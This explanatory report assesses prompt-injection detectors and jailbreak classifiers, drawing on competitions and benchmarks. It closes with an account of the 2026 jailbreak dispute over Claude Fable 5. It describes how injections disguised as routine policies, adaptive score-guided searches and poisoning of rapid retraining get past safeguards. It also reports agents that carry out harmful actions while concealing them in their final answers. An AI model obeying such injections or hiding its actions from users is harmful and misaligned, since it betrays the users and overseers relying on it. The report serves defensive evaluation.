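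As a group, people did better than the search. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

How well a detector seems to hold up also depends on what the researchers count. In one scenario with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of people's submissions succeeded without MELON and only 0.4% with it. MELON therefore stopped most individual attempts by people there, although the search could break it in most scenarios. The success rate per submission can also mislead. In a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, people succeeded more often with Prompt Guard 2 (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A detector can't make an agent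 easier to hijack, so people had probably reused attacks that already worked elsewhere.

In these tests, Nasr and colleagues combined a detector with a model, and an injection had to get past the detector and hijack the agent to succeed. They did not test bans, rate limits or a reference monitor. They left out CaMeL and similar designs because in most of the chosen scenarios the agent makes its plan before reading any untrusted text, so the attacks could not have succeeded against those designs.

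They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. This is normal in security research, but an operator also cares about the effort, which was low here. Even PIGuard raised the median number of tries on Gemini only from 13 to 46, counting just the scenarios the search broke. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

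### Why a routine office rule looks harmless

Many of the successful injections did not look like attacks. Some were phrased as company policies that required the assistant to take an extra step. Real emails often contain such policies. Whether one is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether the user's request calls for that step, and a detector that receives only the email cannot determine either.

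This limits any detector that scores the text alone. Suppose an attacker could write injections with exactly the same mix of wording as honest emails. The detector would give both the same range of scores, so at every threshold

recall = false-positive rate.

If attack emails were indistinguishable from harmless ones, a detector set to flag 1% of harmless emails would catch only 1% of attacks, and more training data would not help. Real attackers can't imitate harmless emails perfectly, because their text still has to make the agent do something, and that gives a detector some evidence. But the closer the imitation, the less a text-only detector can achieve.

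*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about inspecting incoming text, because the attacker controls that text and can keep rewording it. It proposes checking instead whether each set of tool calls follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

A detector can also take the request into account. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, score each sentence of a document separately and remove the ones that look malicious. Write *φ* for an encoder that turns text into a list of numbers, *q* for the user's request, *d* for the document and *d*₋ⱼ for the document without sentence *j*. The detector's input for sentence *sⱼ* joins two lists:

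*φ*(*sⱼ*) and *φ*(*q*, *d*) − *φ*(*q*, *d*₋ⱼ).

The first describes the sentence alone, and the second measures how much the sentence changes the combined meaning of the request and document. A sentence about payments might change that meaning little if the user asked to pay a bill, but a lot if the user asked for a summary of a meeting.

Giving a detector context, such as the user's request, doesn't always make it better. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gave the request to general-purpose language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections in tool results, still fewer than the best specialised detectors. The paper also gave the request to a small classifier called Sheltron. Sheltron's overall ranking improved, with its AUROC rising from 0.86 to 0.91, but at the strict 1% false-positive rate an operator would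 need, it caught only 9.0% of attacks, down from 20.1%.

### A competition against models with their filters off

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger test of how easily people can hijack agents, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

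Gray Swan asked companies to switch off any filters they normally ran, so the competition tested models alone. The results show how many attacks would remain for a detector to catch, but they don't directly measure detectors.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent carry out a harmful action and the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. Ordinary code checked for the action, and a language model judged the answer. The second condition matters because few users read the log of an agent's tool calls, so they are likely to accept the result if the answer looks normal.

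Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was in between, at 4.8%. The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often four of the models carried out the harmful action, whether or not they concealed it.

| Model | Successful attempts | Share of harmful actions also concealed | Harmful actions, as a share of attempts (calculated) |
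|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2% |

Opus therefore took the harmful action about four times as often as its 0.5% suggests, but its answer usually showed some sign of it. That sign helps if the user can undo the action, but does little if the agent has already sent a private file to a stranger.

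A success rate of 0.5% still leaves a lot of room for a persistent attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Opus faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had succeeded with probability *p* = 0.005, participants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13, or 35%. The successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios, so a single average makes some tasks look safer than they are and others more dangerous. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario.

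The attackers kept finding attacks that worked throughout the competition, and successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The researchers later took the 44 collected attacks that had worked on Opus and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

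Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for, information that real attackers usually lack. Gray Swan also turned off step-by-step reasoning for most of the models. Companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are out of date, but any model will show a gap between the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios broken.

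### What Microsoft's combined defences stopped

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge comes closest to testing a whole system. Participants sent an email to a simulated user whose assistant could search the mailbox and send messages. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, that message also had to contain a confidential figure from another email.

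According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, participants knew which defences they faced. But they received far less feedback than Nasr and colleagues' search did. They learned only whether their email had been retrieved, whether a detector had flagged it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message to the right address. They did not see the assistant's reply or a detector's score. The winner pointed out that a real attacker would experiment on their own account, where they could read the replies.

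*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.8% of 370,724 submissions succeeded in the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025. The detectors account for much of this low rate. About 24,400 submissions made the assistant send exactly the message the attack required, but a detector flagged about 21,400 of them (88%).

Avoiding detection also made the attacks weaker. About 12% of the flagged emails made the assistant send the message the attacker wanted, compared with under 2% of the unflagged ones. The clearest commands worked best on the assistant but were the easiest to detect. Attackers couldn't simply copy the wording of honest emails, because that would have reduced their control over the assistant.

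Persistent teams still got past the defences. The next table gives the share of teams that succeeded among those that tried the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. The last column covers all levels and gives the average number of submissions that successful teams made before their first success.

| Defence | What it does | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success |
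|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | Classifies the text | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the emails as data in the prompt | 52.9% | Not given |
| TaskTracker | Reads changes in a model's activations | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | Follows written instructions about attacks on an email assistant | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four together | | 16.6% | Not given |

Results varied very widely between teams, which the averages in the last column don't show. The ranking of the defences still fits the argument about context, since the judge was told it was guarding an email assistant, while Prompt Shield was a general classifier. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a classifier that reads only text can't distinguish instructions the assistant will only summarise from ones it will act on. The judge was also the most expensive defence to run.

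After the main phase, the researchers ran the detectors on all 25,323 submissions that had made the assistant call its email tool, and together the detectors flagged 99.8% of them. Yet one team in six had beaten the full combination at the hardest level. Most of the collected attacks were aimed at some other defence, so the 99.8% recall is weak evidence of how well the combination stops attackers who set out to beat it.

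A second phase, in March and April 2025, used easier mailbox settings but improved defences, and also blocked known attacks and paraphrases of them. Of 90,916 submissions, 0.3% succeeded. Nobody beat all the defences together when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant's model. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that nobody could have, because fewer people took part and the phase lasted only five weeks.

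### The case that newer defences are different

Supporters of classifiers can cite Anthropic's final exchange-classifier system, in which red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, but none was of this kind.

Some developers have also begun to train defences against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues offer some support for this approach, noting that in research on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of attacks gave no lasting protection, but training that kept searching for new attacks gave some.

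Cao and colleagues trained WARD, the guard for web agents, in this way, against an attacker that could see the guard's written reasoning, which reveals more than a confidence score. They report that it stays robust against adaptive attackers even when the sites and attacks differ greatly from those in its training. They also designed the attackers they tested it against.

Other researchers train the agent to resist attacks. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent alongside an attacker that could inject text several times during one task and adjust to what the agent had just done. The researchers kept older versions of both as opponents, so that neither learned to beat only the latest version of the other. They then had stronger models complete tasks under attack and trained the agent on the runs that were safe and successful.

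| Training | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Alongside an adapting attacker | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then on safe examples | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training on fixed attacks cut the success of fixed attacks by more than half, but cut the success of adaptive attacks by only a quarter. This is further evidence that results on fixed attacks don't carry over to adaptive ones. The result in the last row is impressive, especially since the agent also completed more tasks. But the attacker in that test was never trained to beat the finished agent, although it could change its injections during a task.

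Nasr and colleagues did tailor their attacks to each defence. Standard AgentDojo attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which is also a model retrained to resist injections, but their tailored attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The 0.2% for CoER could rise in the same way, but nobody has yet shown whether it would.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik are more cautious about their context-aware detector. They trained it on attacks that a language model paraphrased without checking whether the new versions got past the detector, and they describe these as far weaker than real adaptive attacks. The detector still beat its competitors on security, task completion or both, including against AutoDojo, the program that rewrites injections based on which ones succeed.

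### Whether the results conflict

Attacks on Prompt Guard 2 had a 90% success rate, while 198,000 queries against Anthropic's system exposed one vulnerability. The tests had little in common, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

| Test | What was attacked | Feedback | Tries | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | A detector and an agent | Detector's score and agent's output | Up to 800 per scenario | One working injection in a scenario |
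| Dziemian and colleagues | An agent with filters off | Agent's response and tool calls | 272,000 in total | One harmful action, usually also concealed |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues, main phase | A whole email assistant | Pass or fail at each stage | 370,724 in total | One email with the right address and content |
| Anthropic's red-teaming | A model and its classifiers | Model's answers, with some grading | 198,000 in total | Detailed answers to more than five of eight questions |

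The number of tries can't explain the difference, because Anthropic's red-teamers sent far more queries than the search against Prompt Guard 2 needed, yet found much less.

Part of the reason is that the search received a confidence score after every attempt, which showed whether a change had helped even if the detector still blocked the text. Microsoft's participants were told only whether each attempt passed or failed, and typically needed many more attempts. But most of the teams that faced Prompt Shield in the hardest level still beat it, so hiding the score slows attackers down without stopping them. Scores also can't be hidden if anyone can download the detector, as with Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector.

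The definition of a successful attack matters more. One working injection was enough to break an AgentDojo scenario, while Anthropic looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on most of its questions. In the company's public test of February 2025, 339 people got at least one of the eight answers, but only four got all of them. The system would have looked weak if judged by single answers but strong if judged by universal jailbreaks.

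How well a detector holds up probably depends most on what it has to detect. A detailed account of how to make a chemical weapon is dangerous whoever asked for it, so the text itself contains much of the evidence. An attacker can disguise the answer, but it must still contain the dangerous information, and heavy disguises make the model less capable. A prompt injection, by contrast, only has to produce an ordinary action, such as sending an email, that would be fine if the user had asked for it.

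Anthropic's older pair of classifiers gives some support to this explanation. The pair covered a narrow subject and did far better than the general detectors, even though its output classifier never read the question. Red-teamers found only about one serious vulnerability per 53,000 queries. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's classifiers were also much larger than an 86-million-parameter encoder.

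The results are therefore compatible. Human and automated attackers both beat small, general detectors that read only the incoming text, which is strong evidence against them. The evidence for exchange classifiers covers a few narrow subjects and comes mostly from human attackers looking for universal jailbreaks. It doesn't show that such a classifier would stop injections or survive an automated search with detailed feedback. The UK AI Security Institute's automated jailbreak is a reason for doubt. Guards trained against adaptive attackers may be an improvement, but so far the best results come from their developers.

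### An experiment that would settle it

The most useful experiment would attack all these defences under the same rules. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) already provides much of the method. Its adaptive test runs an agent in an isolated copy of a website and defines success before the attack begins. After each failure, a program identifies which parts of the goal the attack missed, and a language model uses this to revise the injection. The attacker may change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. Attempts continue until one succeeds or the budget runs out.

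Researchers who had not built any of the defences could extend this in four ways.

1. Set every detector to the same false-positive rate on the same harmless traffic, so that none can look robust by blocking almost everything.
2. Train a fresh attacker against each finished defence, and have skilled people attack it as well.
3. Repeat each test with three levels of feedback: the detector's score, pass or fail only, and pass or fail with a ban after repeated alarms.
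4. Report the share of scenarios broken after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries, instead of one success rate.

They should also separate the effect of the subject from that of the design by comparing four classifiers of equal size. Two would look for weapons questions and two for injections. In each pair, one would read only the text and the other would read the whole conversation. If both weapons classifiers held up and both injection classifiers failed, the narrow subject would be the main reason for Anthropic's results. If both classifiers that read the whole conversation held up, developers could expect the same design to work against injections.

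The number of scenarios also limits how low a success rate a test can establish. If attackers break none of *n* independent scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share they could break is about 3/*n*. For the 80 scenarios in the search on AgentDojo, that bound is almost 4%. Showing that the share is below 1% would require about 300 scenarios, all unbroken.

A good result would also become outdated. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests must keep changing because attackers keep finding new techniques and tailor them to each defence. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with new attackers whenever a developer released a new detector or changed the model behind it.

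## How detectors fare on unfamiliar text, and how many harmless prompts they block

Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. They are trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, but in use they also process text unlike any of those examples. A detector may miss an attack because the surrounding text is unfamiliar, or block a harmless prompt because its wording resembles an attack.

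### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure how often harmless prompts set off a detector just because they contain certain words. They looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore". A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of these words, and people checked the results.

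| Detector | Harmless NotInject sentences allowed through | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to act as a detector | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 77.4% |

Apart from Li and Liu's own InjecGuard, only GPT-4o did reasonably well on both measures, and it took about eight seconds per prompt. The small detectors suffered from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. When someone asked whether they could ignore a warning in their code, Protect AI's encoder put most of its attention on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an attack.

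Li and Liu looked for such shortcuts in their own detector by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a shortcut. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, then added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it allowed through rose from 64% to 87%, and it caught slightly more attacks. When they instead trained the original detector further on the same sentences, the share rose only to 68%.

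Models retrained to resist injections learn shortcuts too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. A version of Llama 3 retrained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the original model refused only 4% of the second. The retrained model had apparently learned to treat whatever came last as an attack, because attacks in the training data tend to come late in a prompt.

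### What a high F1 score hides

Developers often summarise a detector's performance in one number, F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is close to 1 only if both precision and recall are. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a DeBERTa encoder that scored 0.988 on 3,918 prompts they had kept out of its training. Their results imply that about 98.9% of its alarms were correct and that it caught about 98.7% of attacks, so

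F1 = 2 × 0.989 × 0.987 / (0.989 + 0.987) = 0.988.

This score overstates the detector's performance because more than half of the test prompts were attacks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, precision would fall to 7% (the first section explains why) and F1 to about 0.13. The harmless test prompts also came from the same sources as the harmless training prompts.

PIDS-Bench therefore adds five stress sets:

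- 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or read like instructions. Of these, 872 come from public collections of chats and instructions, and Shire and Kim wrote the other 600 for the test.
- 405 attacks with disguised characters.
- 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and code, half of them attacks.
- 1,998 reformatted prompts, half of them attacks. Some look like the output of a tool, for example, and others have unrelated text around them.
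- 2,297 prompts that include similar numbers of six types of attack, to check whether a detector misses the rarer types. The two encoders trained for the study caught about 96% or more of every type.

Shire and Kim froze all the test sets and published fingerprints of the files so anyone can check that they haven't changed. They also fixed each detector's threshold before testing. Four of the seven detectors were ready-made, and Shire and Kim trained the other three: a simple model that weighs individual words and word pairs, and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa.

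| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Hard harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks caught | F1, specialist subjects | Reformatted harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weighing model | 0.966 | 41% | 97% | 0.951 | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47% | 99% | 0.889 | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 38% | 99% | 0.960 | 81% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.904 | 22% | 91% | 0.910 | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80% | 97% | 0.795 | 100% |
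| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 15% | 32% | 0.190 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 18% | 48% | 0.792 | 22% |

Only the first three detectors were trained on PIDS-Bench data, so their F1 scores aren't directly comparable with the others'. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 raised the fewest false alarms on hard harmless prompts, but each caught less than half of the attacks in the ordinary test.

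The DeBERTa detector, which had the highest F1, wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of those written for the test. Among the prompts from public collections, it flagged 59% of those that asked the model to play a role or carry out a command, compared with 25% of the others. Security vocabulary also contributes to false alarms. A simple list of keyword rules flagged 23% of the hard harmless prompts, though it caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test.

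These rates don't predict how often an ordinary user would be blocked, because Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult. They matter most to companies whose customers often write about security, such as makers of support tools for programmers.

### Why moving the threshold doesn't help much

Operators normally raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds on their three detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the hard harmless prompts from public collections. This held even after they trained each detector five times from different random starting points. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for the word-weighing model and 28% for DistilBERT.

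In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the hard harmless prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. Few scores were near the threshold, so moving it unblocked few prompts.

The threshold that gave the best F1 also ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across DeBERTa's five training runs, which differed only in their random starting point. Operators therefore can't assume that the old threshold will suit a retrained detector.

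The full search covered only the three detectors trained for the study, so it doesn't rule out that another detector could meet both targets. For Protect AI's detector and DeBERTa-PI, Shire and Kim tried the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of prompts. Protect AI's detector then raised more false alarms, and DeBERTa-PI still flagged 69% of the hard harmless prompts.

Averages across subjects can also hide opposite failures. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms, but rarely flagged harmless code. On legal text it caught 99% of attacks but also flagged about 25% of harmless passages, though this last figure varied widely between training runs. It would therefore miss most attacks on a coding assistant and often block legitimate work at a law firm.

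### A detector can learn which dataset a text came from

Researchers usually pool several datasets, train a detector on part of each and test it on the rest. Fomin (2026) argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that this makes the test too easy. Of the 18 datasets in the study, six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a detector can label some prompts correctly just by recognising their dataset. For example, it can label an email from the energy company Enron harmless because of its format, without checking whether it contains an attack. To see whether this shortcut was available, Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

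In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains a detector on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B this way. Their AUROC was 0.996 in standard testing and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training, so the chance that a random harmless text outscored a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other models, AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

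The Llama probe missed more attacks and flagged more harmless text when its training data included no examples from the dataset it was tested on. It missed 20.6% of attempts to extract a password, up from 0.5%, and flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails, up from 0.8%.

The results also depended heavily on the model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool results, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Neither probe had been trained on examples from InjecAgent.

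Fomin tried seven standard methods of preventing such shortcuts, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. One method removed the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one collection of injected emails but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, which suggests that those parts also help identify attacks. Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to shortcuts, because deleting 14 shortcut features barely changed the AUROC. Other features seem to have taken their place.

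### Tool results don't look like prompts

Most detectors were trained on prompts and documents, but a detector that guards an agent must process records, lists and confirmation messages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested 15 detectors on such text from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The researchers replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a model or an attacker, so every tool result was harmless.

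The detectors' false-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard, which gives the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard, classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, enough to interrupt 60% of the tasks. Its training had stopped most trigger words from causing false positives, but it did not prevent false positives on this kind of text.

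Tests on ordinary text did not reveal such failures. Protect AI's version 2 detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30% of tool results from AgentDojo and 67% of those from τ-bench.

Recall varied just as much between benchmarks. The next table gives the share of attacks that each of four detectors caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless text in each benchmark. BIPIA contains injections in emails, tables and code.

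| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, which explains its high score there. Its training data also included most of the attacks used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the τ-bench attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so prior training on an attack did not help it detect that attack in a tool result. Horizon-Labs' detector had trained on the kind of text agents read, and it did best on both agent benchmarks without training on data from either.

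An operator choosing a detector should therefore test it on tool results from the agent it will protect. False-alarm rates are easier to predict than recall, because detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too.

### Training on harmless look-alikes

Training a detector on more harmless text that resembles attacks can reduce false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) added NotInject examples to a detector's training data, and the detector's false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 65.2% to 0.6%. Raising the threshold instead lowered the rate only to about 5%, and the detector then caught only 36.9% of BIPIA's attacks.

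The 0.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the harmless training and test sentences came from the same collection. To measure how much this matters, Shire and Kim added 419 harmless look-alikes, written in much the same way as the 600 harmless prompts in their stress set, and retrained both encoders.

| Detector and test prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, prompts written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
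| DeBERTa, prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, prompts written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, prompts from public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The look-alikes almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but did little to reduce them on prompts written by real people. Varying the number of look-alikes between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim have not tried look-alikes taken from public chats, which might work better. A company with permission to use its own customers' harmless prompts could try those.

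### Calibration, new training objectives and context

Calibration adjusts a detector's scores to match how often it is right, so that about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 really are attacks. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the detector's raw score *z* by a constant *T* before turning it into a probability:

score = *σ*(*z*/*T*).

Shire and Kim found that the best *T* for DeBERTa was about 2. With that value, the predicted probability for a harmless prompt with a raw score of 4 would drop from 0.98 to 0.88, still well above a threshold of 0.5. Scaling halved the calibration error but did not change the share of hard harmless prompts that DeBERTa flagged. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the scores, so no choice of *T* can improve the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

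Changing what the detector learns to do is more promising. Where guards such as Llama Guard simply predict "safe" or "unsafe", Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built one that hides some of the words and tries to fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. It compares how well the two attempts match the real text *x*:

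score = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe).

A positive score means the label "unsafe" fits the text better. Training covers words throughout the text rather than a single verdict, so one alarming phrase should be less likely to decide the outcome.

On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito, Lek and colleagues' guard allowed 88%. WildGuard, whose average F1 on six other test sets was almost the same, allowed 77%. Llama Guard 4 allowed 93% but had a much lower F1. Lek and colleagues' guard also raised no false alarms on NotInject. They designed it to find harmful requests and answers, so it may not be as good at finding injections in tool results.

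Meta's Prompt Guard provides more direct evidence about injections. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that the first version flagged 32% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, while the second version's 86M model flagged 0.6%. Meta's penalty for overconfidence and its narrower definition of an attack may both have contributed to the drop.

A detector can also use the user's question to judge whether an instruction belongs in a document. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested this on documents retrieved to answer questions. Without the question, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 90% of attacks but flagged 69% of harmless documents, many of them how-to guides full of instructions. Protect AI's detector caught 88.8% of attacks and flagged 7.0% of harmless documents. A detector that was also given the question caught 10.6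 percentage points more attacks than Protect AI's and raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

Context can also make a detector less accurate. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Sheltron caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms when it was given the user's request. Its false-positive rate rose from 11% to 26% on AgentDojo and from 4% to 70% on τ-bench. Sheltron accepts the request as an input, but its documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it to compare the request with a tool result.

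### Retraining on newly seen attacks

Developers can also try to keep up with unfamiliar attacks by quickly retraining their classifiers. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Rapid Response, which other researchers proposed in 2024. If a person or program checking the model's answers notices a jailbreak that got past the classifier, a language model writes several variations of it. The developer then retrains the classifier on these and harmless prompts. The variations help the classifier recognise other versions of the attack, even if the developer has seen only a few examples.

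Anthropic uses this method in the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI has proposed something similar for agents. The method can't stop the first successful uses of a jailbreak, and it depends on someone noticing them. Huang and colleagues showed that attackers can poison the process, so that the retrained classifier blocks harmless prompts or misses jailbreaks. Developers therefore have good reason to test each new version on harmless prompts and known attacks before deploying it.

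### Other languages, disguised characters, long documents and images

Much less is known about how detectors perform in languages other than English. PIDS-Bench is entirely in English. In Fomin's tests, the Llama probe caught only 55.8% of a set of multilingual jailbreaks when it was trained without any of them. Language may not be the only cause, because the probe also did badly on some unfamiliar attacks in English.

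Disguising the characters in attacks had surprisingly little effect on detection in PIDS-Bench. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32% of the disguised attacks, compared with 37% of the ordinary ones. Protect AI's detector caught slightly more of the disguised attacks than of the ordinary ones. Shire and Kim's own detectors caught at least 97% of the disguised attacks, but Shire and Kim had trained them on the same types of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle new ones.

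False alarms also build up when a detector reads a long document in pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives an extreme example, a 2,000-word document that its detector reads in 402 pieces. If the pieces' errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per piece would give a harmless document of that length a 98% chance of being flagged. Keeping the rate for the whole document at 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per piece.

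When a guard reads a long text in one go, its performance can depend on where the harmful passage appears. Lek and colleagues placed a harmful passage at different positions among harmless filler. Several existing guards did much worse when the passage came early in a long prompt, while the new guard performed about equally well at every position.

All of these tests used text, so they give no error rates for instructions hidden in images.

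## How much robustness is enough? The Claude Fable 5 dispute of 2026

A company that relies on a detector has to decide how many missed attacks and false alarms it can accept. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in public. Anthropic had released a model with dangerous hacking skills and relied heavily on classifiers to keep the public from using those skills. Three days after the release, when officials had heard about a way around the classifiers, the government imposed export controls that took the model offline.

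### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the service tells the user.

The tests before launch went well, with one exception. A bug bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But Anthropic also said that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from an American think tank, cites Fable's model card as saying that the British testers had a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended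 it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but skilled testers seem to have been close to one.

Within two days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that they had bypassed Fable's restrictions, and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. It added that Fable had not written some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only public information. Pliny counted any answer the model should have refused as a jailbreak, whereas Anthropic counted only meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

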